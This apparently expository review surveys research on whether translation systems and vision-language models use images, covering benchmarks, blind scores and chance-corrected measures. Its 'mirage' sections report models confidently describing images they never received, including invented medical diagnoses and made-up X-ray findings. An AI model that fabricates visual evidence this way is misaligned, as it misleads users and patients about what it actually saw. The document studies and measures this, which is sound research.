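Image awareness, by Elliott's measure, is about 0.30 for both kinds of post that depend on the picture and 0.11 for those that depend only on slang. The gains are partly due to how the researchers chose the posts. An automatic filter kept a post only if seeing the image raised the score of a Gemini model's translation by at least one point. But the filter can't explain why random images failed to help.

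A large drop in score with a random image does not always show that a model uses images well. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova, 2026) tested six models on short ambiguous sentences and scored the translations with chrF, which counts the character sequences shared with a reference translation. The right image raised every model's score, by 2.1 to 5.8 points. A random image changed most scores by less than one point but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9.2 points, compared with 6.4 points for an image chosen to suggest the wrong meaning. The random images did not systematically push Gemini towards the wrong meaning, so they must have disrupted its translations in some other way. Each model was run only once.

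Training on Multi30K can still make a capable model rely less on images. In *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*, Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B further on the dataset's English–German captions. Average BLEU on the Multi30K tests rose from 34.76 to 38.98. But accuracy fell from 75.33% to 69.33% on a separate test in which the model uses a picture to choose between two translations of an ambiguous sentence.

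Deleting random words from the English captions during training prevented this loss, with an accuracy of 76.00% and a BLEU score of 38.63. Hiding colours, people and other nouns, as Li, Lv and colleagues had done, was less effective, with an accuracy of 72.22%. The most accurate method, at 77.22%, compares the probability of each German word given the right image with its probability given a wrong image or none during training, and penalises mistakes more heavily on words for which the right image makes a large difference.

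## Sentences that cannot be translated correctly without the picture

*Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation* (2024) argues that tests with hidden words do little to measure whether a system can resolve an ambiguity in a complete sentence. Testing that ability requires complete sentences that are ambiguous without a picture. Such sentences turned out to be rare, because the context around an ambiguous word usually makes its meaning clear.

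### Ambiguous words in Multi30K

Lala and Specia (2018), in *Multimodal Lexical Translation*, looked for ambiguous words in the Multi30K captions. Their motivating example was "A man is holding a seal", where "seal" is *Siegel* in German if it means a stamp and *Seehund* if it means the animal. A program matched the English words with their German and French translations and kept the words with more than one translation. Native speakers then removed words that they thought had only one sense. This left 1,108 English words in 98,647 examples. Each example has a sentence, a photograph and the correct translation of the ambiguous word.

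A system scores a point if its output contains the reference's translation of the ambiguous word. By this measure, images made no consistent difference to the scores of the 2017 contest entries. The text-only system from Le Mans and Barcelona got 74.70% of the ambiguous words right in German and 81.34% in French, while the same team's system with images got 73.78% and 81.23%.

Many of the words were easy to guess. "Lean" has four German translations in the training captions, but *lehnen* accounts for 137 of the 153 cases. Lala and Specia measured this imbalance with an ambiguity score:

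*A* = (number of cases with any other translation) / (number with the most common translation).

For "lean", *A* is 16/137, or about 0.12. Always choosing a word's most common translation is right in 1/(1 + *A*) of its training cases, which is 90% for "lean". Lala and Specia made a harder test by dropping words with *A* below 0.2, but always choosing the most common translation can still be right up to 83% of the time for each remaining word. On this test, the team's system with images scored one point lower than its text-only system in German and two points higher in French.

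The scoring also counts near-synonyms as errors. "Hat" can be *Hut*, *Kappe* or *Mütze* in German, depending on the style of hat, and a system that chose a different word from the human translator got no credit.

A more basic problem is that the rest of the sentence often makes an ambiguous word's meaning clear. One of the examples for "subway" refers to the sandwich chain, which is clear without the image because the caption mentions "signs for burger king, mcdonalds, subway, and heineken". Futeral and colleagues found that the text was generally enough to translate the dataset correctly. In *Grounded Word Sense Translation* (Lala, Madhyastha and Specia, 2019), people who labelled the meanings of ambiguous words in a test set needed the image for only 7.8% of the German examples and 8.6% of the French ones.

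Those percentages are for examples chosen for their ambiguous words. Futeral and colleagues searched whole test sets for nouns and verbs with several dictionary meanings, then checked by hand whether the meaning was unclear from the sentence but clear from the image. For translation into French, this was true of 21 captions in the 2016 test set (2.1%), 20 in the 2017 set (2%), and only six (1.3%) in a third set built around ambiguous verbs.

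### Hiding gender by translating into Turkish

Testing a system on more ambiguous sentences is little use if it has never learned to use images. In *Cross-lingual Visual Verb Sense Disambiguation*, Gella, Elliott and Keller (2019) collected captions with ambiguous verbs and translated them into German. In *Vision Matters When It Should*, Li and colleagues used these captions to test systems trained on Multi30K. Giving the systems the wrong images changed BLEU by no more than 0.25 points. This may be partly because some of the verb meanings were rare or missing in Multi30K.

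Li and colleagues then made an ambiguous training set by machine-translating English captions into Turkish. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so a system that translates the captions back into English has to get the gender from somewhere other than the pronoun. They removed captions with words such as "woman" or "king", and those with professions that appeared with only one gender. The resulting dataset, AmbigCaps, has 91,601 captions. For comparison, they translated Multi30K into Turkish and back.

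The table shows how often each system chose the correct gender. Gated Fusion is the model whose gates closed on ordinary Multi30K captions, and the other system places the image features alongside the encoded words.

| System | Multi30K, right image | Multi30K, wrong image | AmbigCaps, right image | AmbigCaps, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.0% | – | 73.9% | – |
| Gated Fusion | 72.2% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 64.4% |
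| Image alongside the text | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.4% | 61.3% |

On Multi30K, both systems with images scored five points higher than the text-only system, but they kept this lead when given the wrong images, so the content of the photographs cannot explain it. On AmbigCaps, wrong images pushed accuracy well below the text-only score. The same designs had therefore learned to use the picture to determine gender. AmbigCaps has three times as many captions as Multi30K and 26 times as many gendered pronouns. Li and colleagues left open whether the number of ambiguous examples or their proportion matters more.

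The text-only system still got 73.9% right with only two genders to choose from. The captions must have contained other clues, or one gender must have been more common.

### Two pictures for each sentence

Futeral and colleagues designed a test on which such guessing gains nothing. CoMMuTE has 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two pictures and two translations, one for each meaning. "We'll have to get rid of that mole" comes with a picture of a skin blemish and one of the animal. The model does not write a translation. It computes the perplexity of both translations given the sentence and one picture, and the translation with the lower perplexity counts as its choice. For a translation *y* of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model gives probabilities *q*(*y*₁), …, *q*(*y*_N),

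PPL(*y*) = [*q*(*y*₁) · *q*(*y*₂) · … · *q*(*y*_N)]^(−1/*N*).

The exponent keeps a longer translation from losing merely because it has more tokens.

Suppose a text-only system gives the animal translation of "mole" a perplexity of 4 and the skin translation a perplexity of 5. It cannot receive the picture, so these scores are the same for both pictures. It chooses the animal both times and is right once. This happens with every sentence, so the system gets exactly 155 of the 310 comparisons right, or 50%, however good its language model is. An exact tie would count as correct, but two different translations almost never tie. Complementary pairs serve the same purpose in VQA.

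The table gives CoMMuTE accuracy for two systems that Futeral and colleagues tested and for Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model that Mąka and colleagues tested in 2026.

| System | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text-only system | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gated Fusion | 50.0 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Futeral and colleagues' system | 67.1 | 59.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
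| The same, trained on Multi30K | 83.1 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| The same, with random English words deleted in training | 85.3 | 76.0 | 80.8 |

Futeral and colleagues added small trainable modules to a strong text-only translator. They trained the system to translate Multi30K captions and to fill in hidden words in other English captions using the pictures. Without the second task, its French accuracy fell to 52.0%. The task therefore helped, although dropping it also removed about two million captioned images from the training data. BLEU did not reflect this drop. On the 2016 French test, the version without the second task scored 67.7, while the full system and its text-only counterpart both scored 67.2.

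Accuracy overstates how often the picture changes the model's choice in the right way. If *A* is the accuracy and *Z* is the share of sentences for which the model chooses wrongly with both pictures, the share for which it chooses correctly with both is 2*A* − 1 + *Z*. A model that chooses wrongly with both is reacting to the pictures in reverse, which should be uncommon in a good model. If *Z* is near zero, 67.1% accuracy means the model chooses correctly with both pictures for about a third of the sentences, and 85.3% means it does so for about 71%.

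Training on Multi30K raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy in French and Czech but lowered it in German. Mąka and colleagues suggest that German is so close to English that the model learns to translate without using the picture. Another possible explanation is that only the German translators worked without the photographs, so training on their captions did not teach the model to use the pictures. Nobody has tested either explanation.

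Other open models score in a similar range. *TowerVision* (Viveiros, Fernandes et al., 2025) tested eight, which scored between 68.3% and 76.7% in German and between 73.5% and 82.4% in Chinese. A model can evidently recognise the right translation on CoMMuTE and still translate badly. Gemma3-4B had the best German score of the eight, but its German translations of Multi30K captions scored only 44.0 on xCOMET, a learned quality measure on which the other seven all scored above 93.

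### Ambiguity in open-ended translation

Testing whether models write the right translation themselves requires a different kind of dataset. *3AM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selected about 26,000 English captions with ambiguous words and paired them with Chinese translations. It found that such data helped systems make better use of images. But *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the captions, such as "A lot of rolls of toilet paper", can be translated without the picture, and that some come with an unrelated one.

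VIDA, published in May 2026, is a stricter selection from 3AM and from MMA, a set of questions about ambiguous sentences. Pan and colleagues narrowed it down in three stages:

1. GPT-4o removed captions that did not match their pictures, which reduced 26,452 pairs to 14,993.
2. Two language models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, read each caption without the picture. Only the 2,500 captions that both judged ambiguous stayed in.
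3. GPT-4o translated these with the help of the picture, and two native Chinese speakers checked and corrected every translation.

DeepSeek-V3 confirmed 94% of the captions that Qwen-Max had labelled ambiguous, and Qwen-Max confirmed 87.5% of those that DeepSeek-V3 had labelled ambiguous. The human reviewers checked whether each translation was fluent, kept the meaning and resolved the ambiguity, but they removed no captions. The evidence that each caption needs its picture therefore comes mainly from the two language models' judgements.

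Pan and colleagues also checked this by removing or swapping the pictures. Another language model, which agreed closely with human judges, decided whether a translation had resolved every ambiguous expression in the caption. These are the shares of test items that passed:

| Model | Right image | No image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.47% | 38.10% | 36.09% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 44.46% | 36.18% | 34.35% |

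Each VIDA caption has only one picture, so a model that guesses the more common meaning will often be right. The 38% scored without a picture therefore doesn't show that the text alone is enough to translate 38% of the items. In CoMMuTE, each sentence has a second picture for the other meaning, so the same guess is right for one picture and wrong for the other.

The right picture added only about eight points, but some of the items require unusual translations. In one group, the reference translation replaces a general noun with whatever the picture shows. One caption uses the word "object", and the model must write "paddle" because the woman in the photograph is holding one. Qwen3.5-27B passed only 12.5% of these 256 items. Many translators would keep "object", as in the English, so failing such an item does not prove that the model missed the paddle. On 312 items with sentence-level ambiguities,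 such as idioms that could also be literal, the picture raised the same model's score from 35.58% to 57.05%.

A model can also recognise what is in the picture and still mistranslate the sentence. Pan and colleagues trained two smaller models to compare the ambiguous words with the picture step by step before giving a final translation. This raised InternVL3-8B's score from 39.81% to 48.78%, compared with 43.77% after ordinary training on the translations. But the models with step-by-step training failed 126 times on items that their ordinarily trained versions had passed. Misreading the picture caused only four of these failures. In 109, the model had reached a correct interpretation and then replaced it with a wrong one.

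### Separating ambiguous words from sentences that need a picture

Wang and colleagues treat ambiguity and the need for a picture as separate questions. They gave English sentences one of three labels, according to what a translator into Chinese would need:

- No ambiguity: "The speed limit is 30."
- Resolved by the text: "He sat on the bank of the river." A bank can be a financial institution, but "of the river" rules that out.
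- Vision needed: "He is holding a bat." Nothing in the sentence indicates whether this is the animal or the sports equipment.

Wang and colleagues took their sentences from 3AM, VIDA and CoMMuTE. One language model listed the possible meanings that would lead to different Chinese translations. Two others, without the picture, labelled whether the sentence alone made the meaning clear, and they agreed on 79% of the labels. A fourth model resolved most of the disagreements. If the meaning was unclear from the sentence, the researchers used an image-matching model to check whether the picture fitted one meaning clearly better than the others, and two people reviewed the close cases. They discarded sentences whose meaning was still unclear with the picture.

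The same two people then reviewed the remaining 3,300 candidates and kept 3,053. Before discussion, they agreed on whether to keep a sentence only 77% of the time. That is modest, given that keeping every sentence would have matched 93% of the final decisions, and some of the labels are probably debatable.

Even so, the labels predicted well where the picture would help. On the 344 test sentences, the picture raised Qwen3.5-9B's average COMET score from 85.75 to 87.79. The 162 sentences labelled as needing vision gained an average of 4.06 points and accounted for about 94% of the total improvement, while neither of the other two groups gained more than 0.32 points. One sentence that needed the picture is "The dummies need to be cleaned". The model translated "dummies" as mannequins without the picture, but correctly as babies' pacifiers with it.

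Two of the three other models that Wang and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. The third, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, gained two points from the picture on sentences that needed it but lost almost three on unambiguous sentences, so an unnecessary picture can make translation worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested ways of deciding from the sentence alone whether to use the picture. A rule that flagged any sentence containing a word from a list of ambiguous terms flagged 69.2% of the sentences whose own text resolved the ambiguity, but only 48.1% of those that needed the picture. A small language model trained on the labels flagged 11.5% of the first group and 84.6% of the second. Using the picture only for the sentences this model flagged, 46% of the total, preserved about 84% of the gain in COMET.

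In the test set, 47% of the sentences need the picture, but this doesn't estimate the share in ordinary text because the test sentences come from datasets built around ambiguity. If only 2% of sentences needed the picture, as Futeral and colleagues found for Multi30K in French, the same 4.06-point gain on those sentences would raise the overall average by 0.08 points.

Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *IMGMT*, tested labels from diagrams and maps on Wikimedia Commons, which nobody had selected for ambiguity. Four vision-language models translated the labels from English, with and without the image. The image changed the chrF score by less than 0.2 points for three models and lowered it from 60.18 to 57.43 for the fourth, Qwen3.5. About 60% of the labels in the dataset are proper names, which seldom need a picture to translate.

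The share of sentences that need the picture also depends on the target language, so Wang and colleagues' labels apply only to translation into Chinese. German uses *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for one outside, while French uses *mur* for both. Li and colleagues found that Multi30K's German translations did not always use the word that fitted the photograph. The direction of translation matters too. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so translating *o* into English may require a picture, but translating either English pronoun into Turkish does not.

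## What current vision-language models score without the image

The question-only networks of 2015 learned almost entirely from a dataset's own training questions. Developers now start with a large language model already trained on textbooks, encyclopaedias and much of the web, then train it to accept images. Such a model can use what it learned from that text to answer some questions blind, even without training on the benchmark. The web text may also have included the benchmark's questions. A blind score therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the benchmark, and it can rise from one model to the next even when the questions stay the same.

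### Larger models and blind scores

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, with and without the images. The table shows the models' accuracy on one of these benchmarks, MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with pictures, tables and diagrams. The blind scores are calculated from each model's accuracy with images and the share of that accuracy it lost without them.

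| Model | With image | Without image | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 34.4 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4 | 49.0 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3 | 35.2 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6 | 49.7 | −1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45.3 | 47.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.8 | 36.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2 | 44.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.0 | 46.5 | 11.5 |

In each family, the smallest model has the lowest blind score, by 8 to 17 points. All the models answer the same questions, so the difference must come from the models.

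Fu and colleagues also argue that larger models depend less on images. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the share of accuracy lost without the image fell from 73–74% for the one- and two-billion-parameter models to 68–70% for the 30-billion-parameter ones. That drop is small, and the shares are unstable on three of the benchmarks, where the models averaged less than 10% accuracy even with the image. On MMMU, the larger InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL models scored higher without the image than the smallest ones did, and also gained more from seeing it.

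All three InternVL3.5 models scored lower on MMMU with the image than without it. Fu and colleagues suspect that these models recall answers from their text training and that the image interferes. Recall would explain the high scores without the image, but not why adding the image lowers them. All three models scored higher with a short written description in place of each image than with the image itself, so the problem seems to be in how they process images.

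### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported that leading models often answer questions about a missing image as if they had received it. The researchers call this a "mirage". They wrote 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without an image. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the non-existent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

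The models invented the details. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with a list of supporting features. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read a Texas number plate. Asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, it reported disease far more often than a normal result. The diagnoses included heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent attention.

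Invented details need not lead to wrong answers on a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three of the benchmarks were general: MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and two sets of questions about videos. The other three covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and expert medical knowledge (MedXpertQA-MM). For each model and benchmark they calculated

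mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image.

Without the image, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The prompts encouraged the models to answer. The prompt for the microscopy questions described the model as a microscopy expert, required it to pick exactly one option based on the image, and named the benchmark. In a separate test, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks, and perhaps some of the test questions.

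They also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the image was greater than the amount the image added. Some of the blind scores they list later for three of the models do not fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without the images, or 37.9%, and scored 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% blind and 68.8% with the images. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, but the difference is large enough to make the 70–80% average uncertain for this model.

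### Correcting for lucky guesses

A mirage score counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of 430 yes/no questions. If a model scores 70% on such a test with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them, its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, although it has retained none of its above-chance accuracy. Guessing alone could therefore put a yes/no benchmark near the top of the range.

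Ye and colleagues, writing in October 2026, subtract the chance level first. If *a*_blind is accuracy without the image, *a*_image accuracy with it and *c* the chance level, then

chance-corrected blind retention = (*a*_blind − *c*) / (*a*_image − *c*).

A simple model of guessing shows why this works. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. With *c* = 1/*k*, its accuracy is

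*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, so *s* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Dividing *s* without the image by *s* with the image cancels 1 − *c* and leaves the formula above. For example, suppose a test has four options per question, and a system knows 20% of the answers without the image and 60% with it, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 40% without the image and 70% with it. The raw ratio is 0.57, but the corrected ratio is 0.15/0.45 = 0.33, which equals 20% divided by 60%.

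Ye and colleagues applied the correction to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. These are its results on multiple-choice questions:

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
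| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, have almost the same raw ratio, but their ratios differ widely once chance is subtracted. Chance on BLINK is 37.7% because many questions have only two or three options. The model scored 3.2 points above chance without images and 11.6 with them, a ratio of about 0.27. On MathVerse it scored 13.4 points above chance without images and 20.5 with them, a ratio of about 0.66. The images therefore account for most of the model's above-chance score on BLINK but only about a third of it on MathVerse.

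The BLINK estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.45) because the model did not do much better than chance even with the images. The MathVerse interval is 0.57 to 0.74, so the two benchmarks still differ clearly.

Retention can depend heavily on the chance level chosen. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions but lets the model reply in its own words. The same model scored 59.8% on it with images and 47.5% without. Its retention is 0.79 if chance is set at zero, as for other free-form answers, but −0.26 if chance is set at 50%. The formula also gives no meaningful value when a model scores at or below chance with the image, as Gemma-3 did on one set of multiple-choice questions.

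The correction also does not remove every kind of guess. If 70% of the answers in a yes/no test are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 20 points above chance without reading the questions. For such a test, the score of the best constant answer is a stricter baseline than 1/*k*.

The published counts are enough to make the same correction for three of the models in *Mirage*. Each cell in the table gives the raw ratio, then the corrected one. The corrected ratios assume four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the other two benchmarks, as Asadi and colleagues describe them.

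| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.73 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.25 |

Subtracting chance accuracy lowers the average ratio of blind to with-image accuracy from 0.63 to 0.47. The models therefore keep almost half of their above-chance accuracy without the image, which is a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision, especially MMMU-Pro, whose makers had removed questions that text-only models could answer. The two medical benchmarks are no easier to answer blind than MMMU-Pro by the raw ratios, which average about 0.63 for all three.

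Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three with images on every benchmark and the lowest without them, so a more capable model does not always have a higher blind score. It may have had less knowledge that helped without the image, or it may more often have detected that the image was missing and given no answer. The counts of correct answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

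### Benchmarks that differ in their need for images

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models from different companies only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times. The average score was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, at 66.7%. On MMMU it was 51.2%.

These figures also include correct guesses. If every AI2D question has four options, a system that could answer 56% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 66.7%. With the chance level that Ye and colleagues calculated for MMMU's multiple-choice questions, a score of 51.2% corresponds to answering about a third without guessing. Yuan and colleagues attribute such scores to wording or options that make only one answer plausible, and to questions about facts that a language model has already learned. For example, a model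 may not need a food-chain diagram to answer a question about what hawks eat.

Other benchmarks are nearly impossible to answer blind. The table gives the averages for the eight models that Fu and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | Task | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region of a photograph | 73.5 | 1.6 |
| CountBench | Count objects in a photograph | 78.6 | 9.5 |
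| InfoVQA | Read information from an infographic | 66.0 | 16.9 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about simple 3D shapes | 88.8 | 38.2 |
| MMMU | Answer university-level questions | 46.5 | 42.7 |

The text of a RefCOCO question is the same whatever the marked region contains, so it gives a language model no clue to the answer. CLEVR's answers are balanced, but many of its questions have only two possible answers, so blind guesses are often right.

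On most of the nine benchmarks, the models did nearly as well with a short description of the picture, written by InternVL3-14B, as with the picture itself. CLEVR was one of the exceptions. In one scene, a small, partly hidden yellow cube was described as appearing "cylindrical or rounded", and a model that relied on the description answered "a cylinder". The same model answered correctly when it had the picture. Scores with descriptions show how much of a benchmark a text-only model could solve if a vision-language model described the images for it. They are not blind scores, because the descriptions carry information from the images.

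Almost all the questions in the June 2026 benchmark by Singla and colleagues appear to require the image. On the original questions, removing the image lowered the six open models' scores by 34 to 61 points, with Qwen3.5-9B falling from 69.3% to 8.7%. On the rewritten and new questions, the average loss was smaller, between 16 and 45 points, but only because the models scored lower with the image to begin with. Phi-4 Multimodal fell just seven points on the questions written from the images alone, from 10.0% to 3.0%, but that was 70% of its score.

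Some of the blind scores are suspiciously low. Several of the benchmarks that supplied the original questions, including AI2D and ScienceQA, normally give answer options, and picking among them at random would score higher than 5–9%. The models may have answered without seeing the options, or may have declined to guess. Either way, the scores are less comparable with the *MMGist* figures than they seem. Singla and colleagues did not run the test on the closed models, partly because of the cost, so nobody knows whether the scores of models with more stored knowledge would drop as much.

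### Chest X-rays and other medical questions

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the X-rays removed. It then scored higher on a private test set than every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and more than 10% higher on average than radiologists.

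The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions earlier. It must have learned patterns that link the benchmark's questions and options to the answers. The radiologists had the images but had not studied the dataset's answers, and neither had the people who answered VQA questions blind in 2015. As far as the comparison shows, the leading models were not trained on ReXVQA either. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA scores can come from text patterns, but it is not evidence that a text-only model can read X-rays or that the other models failed to read them.

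The small model also explained its answers, referring to findings on X-rays it had never received. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations, so a convincing description of visual evidence does not prove that a model used any.

High blind scores in medicine can also have an innocent cause. A case description gives the patient's age, symptoms and history, which doctors use in diagnosis as well. *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* compared two models from 2024 with physicians on written cases, first without and then with the accompanying images:

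| | Text only | Text and images | Share of text-only errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 67% | 18% |
| Physicians | 40% | 79% | 65% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate both with and without the images, but the physicians gained the most from them. Part of the difference is that GPT-4o had only 29 points left to gain. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the room for improvement, and the physicians' gain is still the largest. They needed the images more because they could infer less from the text, but they also made better use of them.

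Models have since improved. *Mirage* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without the images and 77.8% with them. Adding the images therefore cut its errors by 64%, about the same share as for the physicians. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it does not suggest that the model gets little from medical images.

### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

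GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. It had the same information about each question either way, so the difference must come from how it used that information.

Asadi and colleagues propose that the model works in two ways. If it treats the image as missing, it answers cautiously from the obvious content of the question. If it treats the image as present, it builds a plausible picture and draws on hidden patterns that it otherwise leaves unused. If they are right, researchers who look for questions answerable from text alone by asking a model to guess will miss many of them.

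The drop in accuracy may have a more ordinary explanation, because the two prompts differ in more than one way. The second kept the original instructions, including the one to answer from the image, but added that the image had been removed. It also included instructions to give a best guess "based on your knowledge" and to write down the reason. Any of these changes could lower accuracy. A model that has to justify its choice from knowledge may make less use of helpful cues about which option looks like the right answer in a test. Contradictory instructions may also lower accuracy by themselves. Separating these effects would require changing the prompt one part at a time, for example by asking for a reason without mentioning the missing image. The published comparison also covers only one model.

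In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) offer a third account, in which mirages have two causes. The model may answer from the text and ignore visual information ("textual bias"), or it may form an internal representation of something it has not seen and answer from that ("spurious image"). A warning that the image is missing might suppress the second process but not the first, which would explain the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy. The researchers did not test this, as they studied two open models' answers with the image present.

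They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in much the same words with and without the image. They labelled it not mirage-like if the model, when asked without the image, replied that the image was needed. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer. To stop the classifiers from relying on the topic, they used rephrased versions of the same question that had produced one answer of each kind as training data. On VQA-RAD the classifiers were right 72% and 75% of the time for the two models, where chance is 50%. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA they were right between 57% and 68% of the time.

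Ben-Levi and colleagues think that VQA-RAD was easier because its mirages are mostly of one kind, spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix the two. To support this, they measured how much the question text helps a model find the correct answer *a*\*:

PHI = log *p*(*a*\* | question) − log *p*(*a*\* | "What is the answer?").

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, reading the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable on average on MMMU-Pro, but about a third less probable on VQA-RAD. If the question text does not help on VQA-RAD, the model's confident answers there must have another source.

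But they need not come from an imagined picture, and the labels are a weak point. If a model guesses "no" without the X-ray and then correctly sees nothing wrong when shown it, the answer can count as mirage-like even though the model used the image. The paper's highest accuracies, up to 98%, come from classifiers that receive the difference between the activations with and without the image. These accuracies are less impressive than they look because the labels already depend on how similar the two replies are. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and say that only interventions on the activations could confirm it.

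The explanation based on the prompt's wording requires the fewest assumptions and is the easiest to test. Until someone tests it, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence for a separate way of reasoning.

### Learning from gray canvases

Blind tests can also reveal what a model has learned from further training. Developers often improve vision-language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question about an image and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If scores on visual questions then rise, a blind test can help show whether the model has become better at using the image.

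Ye and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. All four versions had the same questions and rewards, but one had the real diagrams, one had written descriptions of them, one had no image, and one had a plain gray canvas in place of every diagram. They repeated each experiment three times. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test questions correctly with the diagrams and 6.8% without.

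| Trained with | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without | Share of the gain from real diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +3.6 | 100% |
| Written descriptions | +17.1 | +3.7 | 72% |
| No image | +13.7 | +4.4 | 57% |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | +3.2 | 52% |

The model trained on gray canvases instead of diagrams made about half of the improvement. With a seven-billion-parameter model the share was 78%, although this comes from one run and has a confidence interval of 64% to 92%. Ye and colleagues call such improvements "blind gains".

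The gains almost vanished when the test diagrams were missing, so the gray-canvas model had not simply learned to guess the answers from the text. It had become better at using diagrams even though it had not learned from them.

The improvement cannot come mainly from the model learning to state its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. On the 497 of 601 questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, the two versions trained without visual information still made 51% and 54% of the improvement. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that training strengthened skills that do not involve vision, which the model could then apply to whatever it read from a diagram. In a geometry problem, for instance, a model that already reads the labelled lengths correctly will score higher if it gets better at algebra.

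Further tests fit this explanation. Training on gray canvases improved the model's ability to read a value at a marked position in a plot by 13.8 points, almost as much as training on real diagrams (14.3). The model's ability to find a named point and read its coordinates changed little, by −2.8 points with gray canvases and +1.8 with real diagrams.

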